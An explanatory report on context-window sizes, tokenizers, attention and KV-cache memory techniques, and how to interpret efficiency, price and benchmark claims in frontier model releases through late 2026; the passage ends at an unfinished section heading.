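# Context window size and efficiency gains between generations of frontier language models

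## Context windows, tokens and the kinds of efficiency

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token, or small piece of text, at a time. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens that its developer says it can take into account at once. Developers now release new versions of frontier models, the most capable of their day, every few months. They often say that a new version can read longer inputs, or do the same work with fewer tokens, less money or less computation. At the end of 2026, a window of about a million tokens is normal for frontier models. For example, *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives this size for all the company's newest Claude models.

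### How a model reads and writes

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The tokenizer tends to keep common words whole and split rare ones. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it.

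The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again. A 500-word answer takes roughly 670 of these rounds.

Tokenizers differ between developers, and sometimes between two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the tokenizer the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 750,000 with the previous one. The stated window stayed at a million tokens, but it now holds about a quarter less English text. Converting windows to words therefore gives a more accurate comparison across generations, and counting the tokens in one's own document is better still.

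What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A report pasted into the context window can change the next answer, but it does not change the weights, and a new conversation starts without it. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, and Google's *Long context* compares it to short-term memory. In Google's example, researchers gave a Gemini model a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model combined the knowledge of Kalamang in its window with the general language skill in its weights, and translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

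Text can also be stored outside the model, in files or databases. It takes up no room in the window until a program loads it or the model loads it using a tool. Chat products that "remember" a user from one week to the next usually do so by saving notes and putting them into a later window.

### What fills the window

Nearly everything that passes between the user, the software and the model counts toward the limit. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), descriptions of the tools the model can use, the conversation so far, documents and images, tool results, and the model's output. A user sees only part of this. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the company's coding tool, a 4,200-token system prompt is in place before the user types anything.

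Reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, are the ones people most often forget. Developers usually hide them or show only a summary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this extra computation. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. In the sample usage record on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible answer. A model can use its whole token allowance on reasoning and stop before writing any of the visible answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

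The stated window is larger than the longest document a model will accept because it also includes the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens and an output limit (the most tokens the model may write in one response) of 128,000, which add up to the stated window of 1,050,000.

Developers also differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns in the context window. Anthropic's newer models keep it, and it counts as input, while the interface to most of its older models removes it. The same conversation can therefore fill windows of equal size at different rates.

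Caching, by contrast, frees no space in the context window, because the repeated tokens still count toward it. While a model processes a text, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values. The KV cache stores them so that the model can continue without reprocessing earlier tokens. With prompt caching, the developer keeps the KV cache between requests and charges less for the repeated input.

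None of these limits measures how well a model handles what is in the window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows. In this report, "usable length" means the input length up to which a model still reaches a chosen accuracy on a given test. It can be much shorter than the window.

### From pages to days of work

Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Google says one million tokens is equivalent to 50,000 lines of code, eight English novels of average length, or the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes.

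These comparisons suit cases where a person gives a model something to read. But models are now often used as agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier systems by the fact that they act directly on the systems they connect to. The software that turns a model into an agent is called the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (2026) defines it as everything in the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the system prompt and the code that passes the model's requests to its tools. Running the same model in two different scaffolds can produce different results at very different costs.

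An agent can process far more tokens than its window holds. After each tool call the scaffold adds the result to the conversation, and, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, the next call to the model receives everything accumulated so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000. Its hundredth request is 208,000 tokens long, which fits easily into a window of a million, but the hundred requests total 10.9 million input tokens. Doubling the number of steps to 200 almost quadruples the total, to 41.8 million.

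Real use shows the same pattern. At the company studied in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), programmers' agents sent Claude Opus requests averaging about 480,000 input tokens. Over the whole period, the model processed about 760 input tokens for each output token. In the coding tasks of *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), cached input, which the model had already processed, was the largest category of tokens in every phase of the work.

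Models can now work on a single task for a day or more, and some of these tasks would take a person weeks. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an agent that built a design tool from an empty folder in about 25 hours of continuous work, using about 13 million tokens and producing about 30,000 lines of code. The agent could reopen files containing its specification, plan and progress log, which kept the goal stable however much text had passed through the context window. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code. This took 14 hours and cost $251, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Runs this long commonly depend on compaction, which replaces the older part of the working history with a summary.

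Researchers compare models on such work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench, for instance, gives an agent real problem reports from software projects and runs tests on the changes it proposes. Some of the models compared are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

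### Four things called efficiency

Training efficiency is how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes gains in it to better algorithms, data and training techniques. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months at fixed performance (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At the central rate, a developer could match last year's model with about 37% of the computation. Forecasters often multiply the computation in a training run by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date and call the product effective compute.

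A second kind of efficiency concerns how much calculation and memory a trained model needs to read or write one token. Developers can reduce both through extra training. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or on far more text than would make the best use of the available training computation (overtraining). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction in the computation needed to run a model requires between ten and a hundred times more training computation.

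Token efficiency is how few tokens a model needs to finish a task at a given quality. In the company study above, the setup with Claude Opus produced 20.2 million output tokens, while a setup with GLM, an open-weight model, produced 5.06 million for a comparable volume of code. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* attributes the difference to long reasoning and to an agent that kept rewriting whole files. The factor of four is rough because the company compared two periods of ordinary work instead of running the same tasks on both setups. It also reflects each model together with its scaffold, so it shows little about the model alone.

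The fourth meaning is a lower price, which is the easiest figure for outsiders to see. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its successor at $8 and $40. This 20% cut could come from cheaper chips, less work per token or a thinner profit margin, and the cause can't be determined from the price list. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by studying the price of a fixed level of performance, which falls much faster than the list prices of the best models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports raw declines of 9 to 900 times per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers only open-weight models, where competition leaves sellers little margin, and removes the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining decline is a factor of about 3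 per year, so treating the raw fall in prices as technical progress would greatly overstate that progress.

A hypothetical example shows how the four kinds of efficiency can diverge. A developer replaces version 1 of a model with version 2, which reaches the same benchmark score and completes the same share of tasks. For simplicity, all tokens have the same price.

| Quantity | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
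|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training computation for the same score | 100 units | 60 units | 40% less |
| Hardware work per token | 1.0 unit | 0.7 units | 30% less |
| Tokens per task | 200,000 | 300,000 | 50% more |
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $4.00 | 20% less |
| Hardware work per task | 200,000 units | 210,000 units | 5% more |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $1.20 | 20% more |

The developer can truthfully call version 2 more efficient in three ways, but the customer pays a fifth more for each finished task because its longer reasoning uses enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token. Cost per task, the total price of all tokens used on a task, captures this increase. It should include failed attempts, and a careful source will specify whether it does.

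In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 at the same price per token as Opus 4.6. Its new tokenizer turned the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so reading a page could cost up to 35% more. The model also reasoned more at higher effort settings, but on Anthropic's internal coding test it used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 at every effort level. The effect on a customer's bill depended on the work, and Anthropic advised customers to measure it on their own traffic.

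Analysts use these figures for forecasting and risk assessment. Forecasters extend trends in window size, efficiency and time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate) to estimate what later models will do and when. Risk assessors ask whether a longer window or a cheaper task changes a model's risk profile, meaning the harms it could cause or enable, how likely they are, and who could cause them.

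## What a long context costs in memory and computation

Every token in a context window takes up memory and adds computation. For very long inputs, much of this memory and computation goes to attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the model uses attention to connect "it" with "cat". Since 2022, developers have reduced the memory that attention needs for a million tokens from more than 100 terabytes to less than one gigabyte. These savings are a large part of why providers can offer million-token windows today.

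### How attention works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which is revised by each layer in turn. Within a layer, the model computes three shorter lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what would be relevant to the token, the key is a label for the token, and the value is the information the token contributes to other tokens.

The calculation for "it" goes like this:

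1. The model multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. Dividing the sum by the square root of the key's length gives that token's score.
2. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is e^score divided by the total of e^score over all the tokens.
3. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The layer uses this total to revise the list for "it".

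With only three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of the result would come from the first token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. One head might learn to connect pronouns with nouns, and another to connect closing brackets with opening ones.

In this standard form, known as dense attention, the model scores each token against itself and every token before it. A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such pairs, which is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens. Doubling the text therefore roughly quadruples the work. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, gives 8.6 billion operations per layer at 128,000 tokens and 549 billion at a million, so a text about eight times as long takes about 64 times as much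 attention work.

Outside attention, the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, because the other parts of each layer process each token separately. The total computation for reading n tokens therefore has the form an + bn². In short prompts the first term dominates, so computation grows almost linearly. The squared term becomes larger beyond some length that depends on the model's design.

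### Reading the input and writing the output

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already available, so the hardware can process them in parallel. Engineers call this stage prefill. For long prompts, the hardware's computing speed limits how quickly prefill finishes, and the user has to wait for it before the first word appears.

Models write, or decode, one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the model compares one query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the attention work per token grows linearly with the length of the text. The hardware must also fetch the model's weights and the stored keys and values from memory for every token, so memory speed often limits decoding more than calculation speed does.

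The KV cache can hold keys and values for the whole conversation because they don't change once the model has computed them. Queries and scores aren't needed again after they're used, so the software discards them.

### The size of the KV cache

For a standard model, the size of the cache follows from four properties of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

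The 2 stands for one key and one value. The head dimension is how many numbers each of them contains. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for a million tokens then needs about 328 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache would fill more than four of them before counting the model's weights. The model has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, which would take about a tenth of a second with memory that delivers 3 terabytes per second.

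With 64 key-value heads and everything else the same, the cache would take 2,621,440 bytes per token, or about 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens, enough to fill 33 H100s. A provider can serve many customers with one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so cache size largely determines how many long conversations a machine can handle at once.

The configuration file of an open-weight model usually lists the four numbers. The most common mistake is to use the number of query heads instead of the number of key-value heads, which is often smaller. In the example above, with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, that mistake would overstate the cache eightfold. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't publish these numbers, so outsiders can only estimate the cache.

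### Removing the score table

Before 2022, the cache was a smaller problem than the attention scores, which standard software computed for a whole prompt at once and held in memory as a table with a row and a column for every token. With a million tokens, 64 heads and 2 bytes per score, the table for a single layer takes up 128 terabytes. *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), by the software company three.dev, adds the cache and gives a total of 130.5 terabytes for Llama 1 65B, an early Meta model.

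*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute the same result without storing the full table of scores. The software loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for that block, adds their contribution to a running total, and discards the scores before moving to the next block. This made the attention calculation 7.6 times faster in the paper's test, because the chip spent less time moving data to and from its main memory.

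FlashAttention calculates exact attention, so it doesn't reduce quality. But it doesn't shrink the KV cache, and as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out, computation still grows with the square of the context length. After FlashAttention, the cache became the main memory problem, and this quadratic growth remained the main computing problem.

### Shrinking the cache

Later techniques each reduce one or more factors in the cache formula. The sizes below are three.dev's figures for a million tokens. They are calculated in powers of two, so the 328 GB calculated above appears as 320 GB.

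| Model | What changed | Factor it reduces | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Llama 1 65B | Starting point, 64 key-value heads | – | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B | Grouped-query attention | Key-value heads | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multi-head latent attention | Numbers stored per layer | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8-bit cache | Bytes per value | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compressed attention | Entries per token | 3.4 GB |
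| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Shared caches, 4-bit values | Layers with their own cache, bytes per value | 890 MB |

These models also differ in size and number of layers, so the ratio between two rows is only a rough measure of what a technique saves.

**Grouped-query attention** lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 query heads in groups of eight, the model stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer instead of 64 of each. It still computes a score for every query head, so the amount of computation barely changes. Heads in the same group may lose some of their ability to pick out different things. In the extreme version, multi-query attention, which dates from 2019, all the query heads share a single set. DeepSeek's newest models use a form of it.

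**Multi-head latent attention** stores one compressed list per token in each layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all its heads. In the formula, a single smaller number replaces 2 × key-value heads × head dimension. The compressed list can lose detail, although the model learns in training which details to preserve. Ramirez and colleagues note that the computation needed to read a context still grows with the square of its length.

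**Lower-precision caches** store each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 would cut the example cache from 328 GB to 164 GB, and 4 bits would cut it to 82 GB, plus a little for the scale factors that keep the rounded numbers in range. Rounding introduces errors, which developers limit by simulating the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it, and by keeping the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

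**Sparse attention** uses only some of the earlier tokens. In the simplest version, a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent few hundred or few thousand. This caps the cache size and the computation per token, but the layer can't retrieve anything older. More flexible versions choose tokens by content. These save computation but not necessarily memory, because the model must keep every token's cache entry in case a later query selects it. DeepSeek-V3.2 stores an additional key per token for its selection step, which is one reason its 8-bit cache is more than half the size of its predecessor's.

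**Compressed attention** merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. This reduces memory and computation but may blur details such as an exact number or name.

Some developers go further and replace attention in most layers with a recurrent method, which updates a summary of fixed size as it reads. The summary takes up the same space after a million tokens as after a thousand. It can't preserve everything word for word, so most of these models are hybrids that keep some attention layers. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two Chinese open-weight models, have three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention. In the 80-layer example, that ratio would leave 20 layers with a growing cache and reduce the total cache to 82 GB.

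Ramirez and colleagues report that the Chinese developer MiniMax mixed the two kinds of layer in its M1 model but returned to full attention throughout in M2. During development, the hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but fallen behind on multi-step reasoning problems, especially at larger scale. A developer that runs only the standard benchmarks can therefore miss the loss of quality from a more efficient design.

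### How DeepSeek reached 890 MB

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and designs, combined most of these techniques. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, that alternate two kinds of attention layer. One kind merges every 4 tokens into one entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, then picks the entries most relevant to each new token, 512 in Flash and 1,024 in Pro. At a million tokens there are 250,000 entries, so Flash uses about 0.2% of them. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, roughly 7,800 at a million tokens. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

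At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of DeepSeek-V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. Flash needs 10% and 7%. These large savings in computation don't remove the squared term, because the indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries to find the best 512, and the number of entries grows with the text. Ramirez and colleagues, who work for a company with a competing design, calculate that in an earlier DeepSeek model the indexer needs more computation than the attention itself beyond about 52,000 tokens.

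*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, mainly by sharing caches between layers. Of the model's 40 layers, 2 use only the latest 128 tokens and 4 build a cache of the whole text. The other 34 reuse one of those four caches. The published settings reproduce the total:

- Three of the four caches hold one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth holds one for every token. Together they hold 2.5 entries per token.
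- Each entry contains 512 numbers of 4 bits (256 bytes) and their scale factors (32 bytes). It also has a 128-number key for the indexer, which takes up 68 bytes with its scale factors. That makes 356 bytes.
- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, or 890 MB for a million tokens.

This is about 1/368 of the cache in the 8-head example. The figure excludes the weights, which are still too large for a typical laptop. Even at half a byte each, the model's 552 billion main parameters take up 276 GB. The figure also excludes the cache for the latest 128 tokens, which takes up a few megabytes however long the text is.

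The same design reduces the computation needed to read a prompt. The first 20 layers produce all the information about the distant text that the last 20 use, so most of the prompt does not have to pass through those last 20. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Later indexers also search only the 16,384 positions that an earlier one shortlisted. As a result, going from a context of 4,000 tokens to one of a million, 256 times as long, increases the computation per written token by only a quarter.

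*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that sharing one selection of entries across the whole network limits performance, so four of the layers that share a cache make a fresh selection from it. DeepSeek found only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache, and the new base model scored 45.2 on a long-document benchmark, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash. But the new model also has nearly twice as many parameters and more training data, which could have made up for a loss from the compression. DeepSeek warns that errors in selecting entries could still reduce performance on untested kinds of input.

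### How prompt caching works

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same 100,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. With prompt caching, the provider loads the KV cache saved from the first request, and the model processes only the tokens that follow.

The cache can only be reused from the first token of a prompt up to the first difference. If a program puts the current time at the top of its prompt, almost nothing after it can come from the cache. In a speed test, Epoch AI inserted a new 16-digit number after about the first 2,000 tokens of each request so that the model would have to process the rest without the cache.

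Agents benefit most from caching. In the earlier example of an agent making a hundred requests, only 208,000 of the 10.9 million input tokens were new, so with perfect caching the model would process about 2% of the total. Developers discount cached tokens by different amounts, which affects the cost of a task.

Providers usually store saved caches on solid-state drives, and a smaller cache can stay available for longer. DeepSeek keeps the main cache of V4.1-Flash for at least 72 hours. It keeps the uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens only for minutes, since they are rarely useful once a session ends. If a customer returns later, the system rebuilds those entries approximately by reprocessing 128 tokens. An exact rebuild would require 128 tokens for each of the 40 layers, or 5,120. DeepSeek reports that the approximation barely affects the answers. Discarding these entries and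 using a smaller main cache together reduce long-term storage to about an eighth of what V4-Flash needed.

### Training a model for a longer window

Even with enough memory, a model may not work well on texts much longer than those it was trained on. One reason is how it represents token order. Attention alone gives the same scores however the earlier tokens are arranged, so it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Models therefore need a position encoding, which adds information about each token's position.

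Many models, including DeepSeek-V4, use rotary position embedding. It groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query at position 1,000 and a key at position 990 depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance of 10. The same query and key at positions 50,000 and 49,990 get the same score. Some pairs rotate quickly and capture small distances, while others rotate slowly and capture large ones.

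A model trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens has not been trained on the slow rotations that correspond to a distance of 500,000 tokens. Methods such as YaRN rescale the rotations so that longer distances fall within the range covered in training. Further training on long texts then adapts the model to the rescaled rotations.

Developers usually extend the window in stages, because training on long texts takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4.1-Flash has more efficient attention, so DeepSeek could start training it at 64,000. It moved to a million after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion training tokens, so about a quarter of the training took place at full length. Ramirez and colleagues used YaRN to extend the window of an existing open-weight model from 262,000 tokens to 512,000, then one million and then two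 million, training it further on books, long documents and whole code repositories between the stages.

Extending a window can damage other abilities. In earlier versions of that model, retrieval from long texts improved but scores on knowledge tests fell, and the team had to add training stages to restore those scores. Beyond about 8 million tokens, some values also became too small for the 16-bit format, which caused numerical problems. A model may accept far longer inputs than those it mostly trained on, which is one reason to measure its usable length separately.

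### Testing a claim of near-linear growth

Subquadratic, the company behind that model, released SubQ Savant, with a 4-million-token window, on 2 December 2026. The company had launched in May with a 12-million-token model. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, said he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

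Savant uses sparse attention that selects tokens by content. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) states that the computation for both selection and attention grows linearly with the length of the input. This would avoid the quadratic growth of DeepSeek's indexer. The company calculates that at 4 million tokens, an attention layer needs 575 times less computation to read the input than with dense attention. It hasn't explained how the selection works, so outsiders can only judge the claim by measuring the model's behaviour.

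The company also reports that the first token takes 10.28 seconds to arrive with an input of 1 million tokens and 45.00 seconds with 4 million. The table compares these times with purely linear and purely quadratic growth, and with curves that Epoch AI fitted to its own measurements of other models. The 4-million-token times for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 come from extending those curves far beyond the input lengths these models accept.

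| | 1M tokens | 4M tokens | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SubQ Savant (company's figures) | 10.28 s | 45.00 s | 4.4 |
| Linear growth from 10.28 s | 10.28 s | 41.12 s | 4.0 |
| Quadratic growth from 10.28 s | 10.28 s | 164.48 s | 16.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (fitted curve) | 33.6 s | 269.5 s | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (fitted line) | 13.4 s | 52.2 s | 3.9 |

Savant's wait was 4.4 times as long when the input was 4 times as long. If waiting time follows a power of the input length, the exponent is ln(4.38)/ln(4), or about 1.07, where 1 would be linear and 2 quadratic. Over this range, the figures fit the claim of near-linear growth and rule out a curve dominated by the squared term.

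Epoch AI's method allows a finer comparison by fitting each model's waiting time with the formula α + βx + γx², where x is the input in millions of tokens, α is a fixed delay and γ measures the curvature. GPT-6 Astra has a γ of 11.6. Claude Sonnet 5 has a γ of −0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Savant's two data points can't determine three unknowns, but assuming a fixed delay of 0 to 1.5 seconds gives a γ of 0.3 to 0.7, much closer to Claude Sonnet 5's than to GPT-6 Astra's.

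Curvature can also change between versions of a model. Epoch AI found a γ of 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol and 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer version was slower to respond to 50,000 tokens (2.34 seconds against 1.32) but faster at 850,000 (15.14 seconds against 17.43). Speed comparisons between versions therefore need to include the input length.

Waiting time measures computation only indirectly, because it includes network delays and queues, and a provider could make growth look linear by assigning more chips to longer requests. Ramirez and colleagues avoided this problem for the earlier SubQ model by timing a single attention layer on one H100. At a million tokens, the SubQ layer took 966 milliseconds, while dense attention with a newer version of FlashAttention took 54,164 milliseconds. This is better evidence that the mechanism reduces computation, but it also comes from the company and concerns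 an older model.

An independent test of Savant could follow the procedure Epoch AI used for Claude Sonnet 5. Epoch AI timed the model on eight input lengths between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens, 14 times each and in random order, with reasoning switched off and a one-word answer. Repeating this up to 4 million tokens would show whether the small excess over linear growth is noise, a fixed overhead or the start of faster-than-linear growth.

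## Reading the figures in a model's release

Anyone with access to a model can time its answers. Most other figures in a release depend on choices the developer made, such as how long the model reasoned or which scaffold it ran in. Developers usually put the claims in an announcement, with conditions in the footnotes. A model page lists limits and prices, and a system card, the developer's report on tests and safety, describes the test methods at greater length. A reader can work through them like this:

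1. From the model page, write down the window, the largest input, the output limit and any price that changes with length.
2. Do the same for the previous version and mark what changed.
3. For each gain in the announcement, note the test and its version, the reasoning effort, the scaffold and the model used for comparison.
4. Search the system card for whatever is still missing. If it isn't there either, the size of the gain may be real but its cause is unknown.

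### Limits and prices

GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens can hold at most 922,000 tokens of input, so an archive of a million tokens doesn't fit. The window didn't grow with this release. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same window and the same output limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 and all the GPT-5.6 models. The current version lists the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

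Some output limits depend on how a request is processed. NDTV Profit, citing the model card of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, reports a limit of 64,000 tokens for ordinary requests and up to a million in background processing. An output of a million tokens would leave almost no room for input in Neon's million-token window. Anthropic raises the limit for several Claude models, including Opus 5, from 128,000 tokens to 300,000 in batch mode, where customers submit jobs for later processing.

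List prices can also depend on length. When a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by half. The higher prices apply to the whole request, so an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the same threshold for GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* does not mention it where it announces the prices.

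These figures are as of the start of December 2026, and the prices, per million tokens, come from the developers' pages. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* also gives the context window for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Window | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
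| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | $3 | $0.15 | $15 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's context window holds roughly 790,000 English words, while a million tokens on Anthropic's current tokenizer hold about 555,000, even though the first two windows look almost equal.

A change of tokenizer can reverse an efficiency claim. Suppose a new version uses 10% more tokens per task than the old one, but its tokenizer turns the same text into 1.35 times as many tokens, the highest ratio Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7. The new version then wrote 1.10 / 1.35 = 0.81 times as much text, or 19% less. Running the same few documents through both tokenizers and dividing the counts gives the ratio for a particular kind of work. Customers still pay for the tokens, so cost estimates should use the uncorrected 10% increase.

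### The settings behind a score

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from low to max. OpenAI notes under its results that each score is the highest the model achieved at any level. Customers who use a lower setting may therefore get worse results, and two rows of the same table may come from different settings. Choosing the highest score also tends to overstate performance, because scores vary by chance. If all five levels were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five would on average be 2.3 points too high.

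Anthropic reports scores for Fable 5.2 and its rivals at the highest available effort setting, except where its table notes otherwise. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, for example, Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. News reports can get these settings wrong. NDTV Profit says Gemini 4 Neon ran at "high" effort for its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent average of several tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists the same score at xhigh, the next level up.

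Test versions also matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62, reported by Mynavi News, comes from version 5.0.1 of that index. GPT-6 Astra scores about 57 on the same version, so the gain is about five points. Comparing the 62 with GPT-6 Astra's 61.2 on version 4.1.1 would make the gain look like only one point.

Even on the same version of a benchmark, reported scores for the same model can differ. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% in OpenAI's September announcement and 68.1% in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2. OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by 9 points and set a new high. A 9-point gain from 64.6% would give 73.6%, which is below Fable 5.2's 74.6%, while the same gain from 68.1% would give 77.1%. The claim of a new high is therefore consistent only with the higher starting score.

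A better harness can account for much of an apparent gain. Google reports that Neon solves 12.8% of SWE-sweep, a software engineering test, in a simple harness called mini-SWE, and 39.0% in Antigravity, Google's coding product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar gap on his weblog for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the benchmark's default harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 in a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

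To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, a tester needs results for both the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds. Announcements often provide only two of these four results, the old model in the old scaffold and the new model in the new one.

Many efficiency claims compare a model only with its predecessor. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of long professional projects. The test is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or add another developer's model to it.

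Comparisons with rivals need checking too. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at xhigh effort on all 122 tasks. Fable ran at its maximum setting, and its score covers only 113 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. If Fable had scored 60% on the 113 tasks, full credit on the other nine would raise its average by about 3 points, so Astra would still lead. The difference in effort matters more for OpenAI's claim about cost, since a model usually uses the most tokens at its maximum setting.

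Anthropic's table has a similar problem. The cybersecurity scores in its Fable 5.2 column come from Mythos 5.2, a version with restricted access, and Anthropic automatically sends many Fable customers' cybersecurity questions to an older model, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer gets. On one of these tests, each developer's score also comes from a different set of tasks, so readers can't use those scores to rank the models.

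### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

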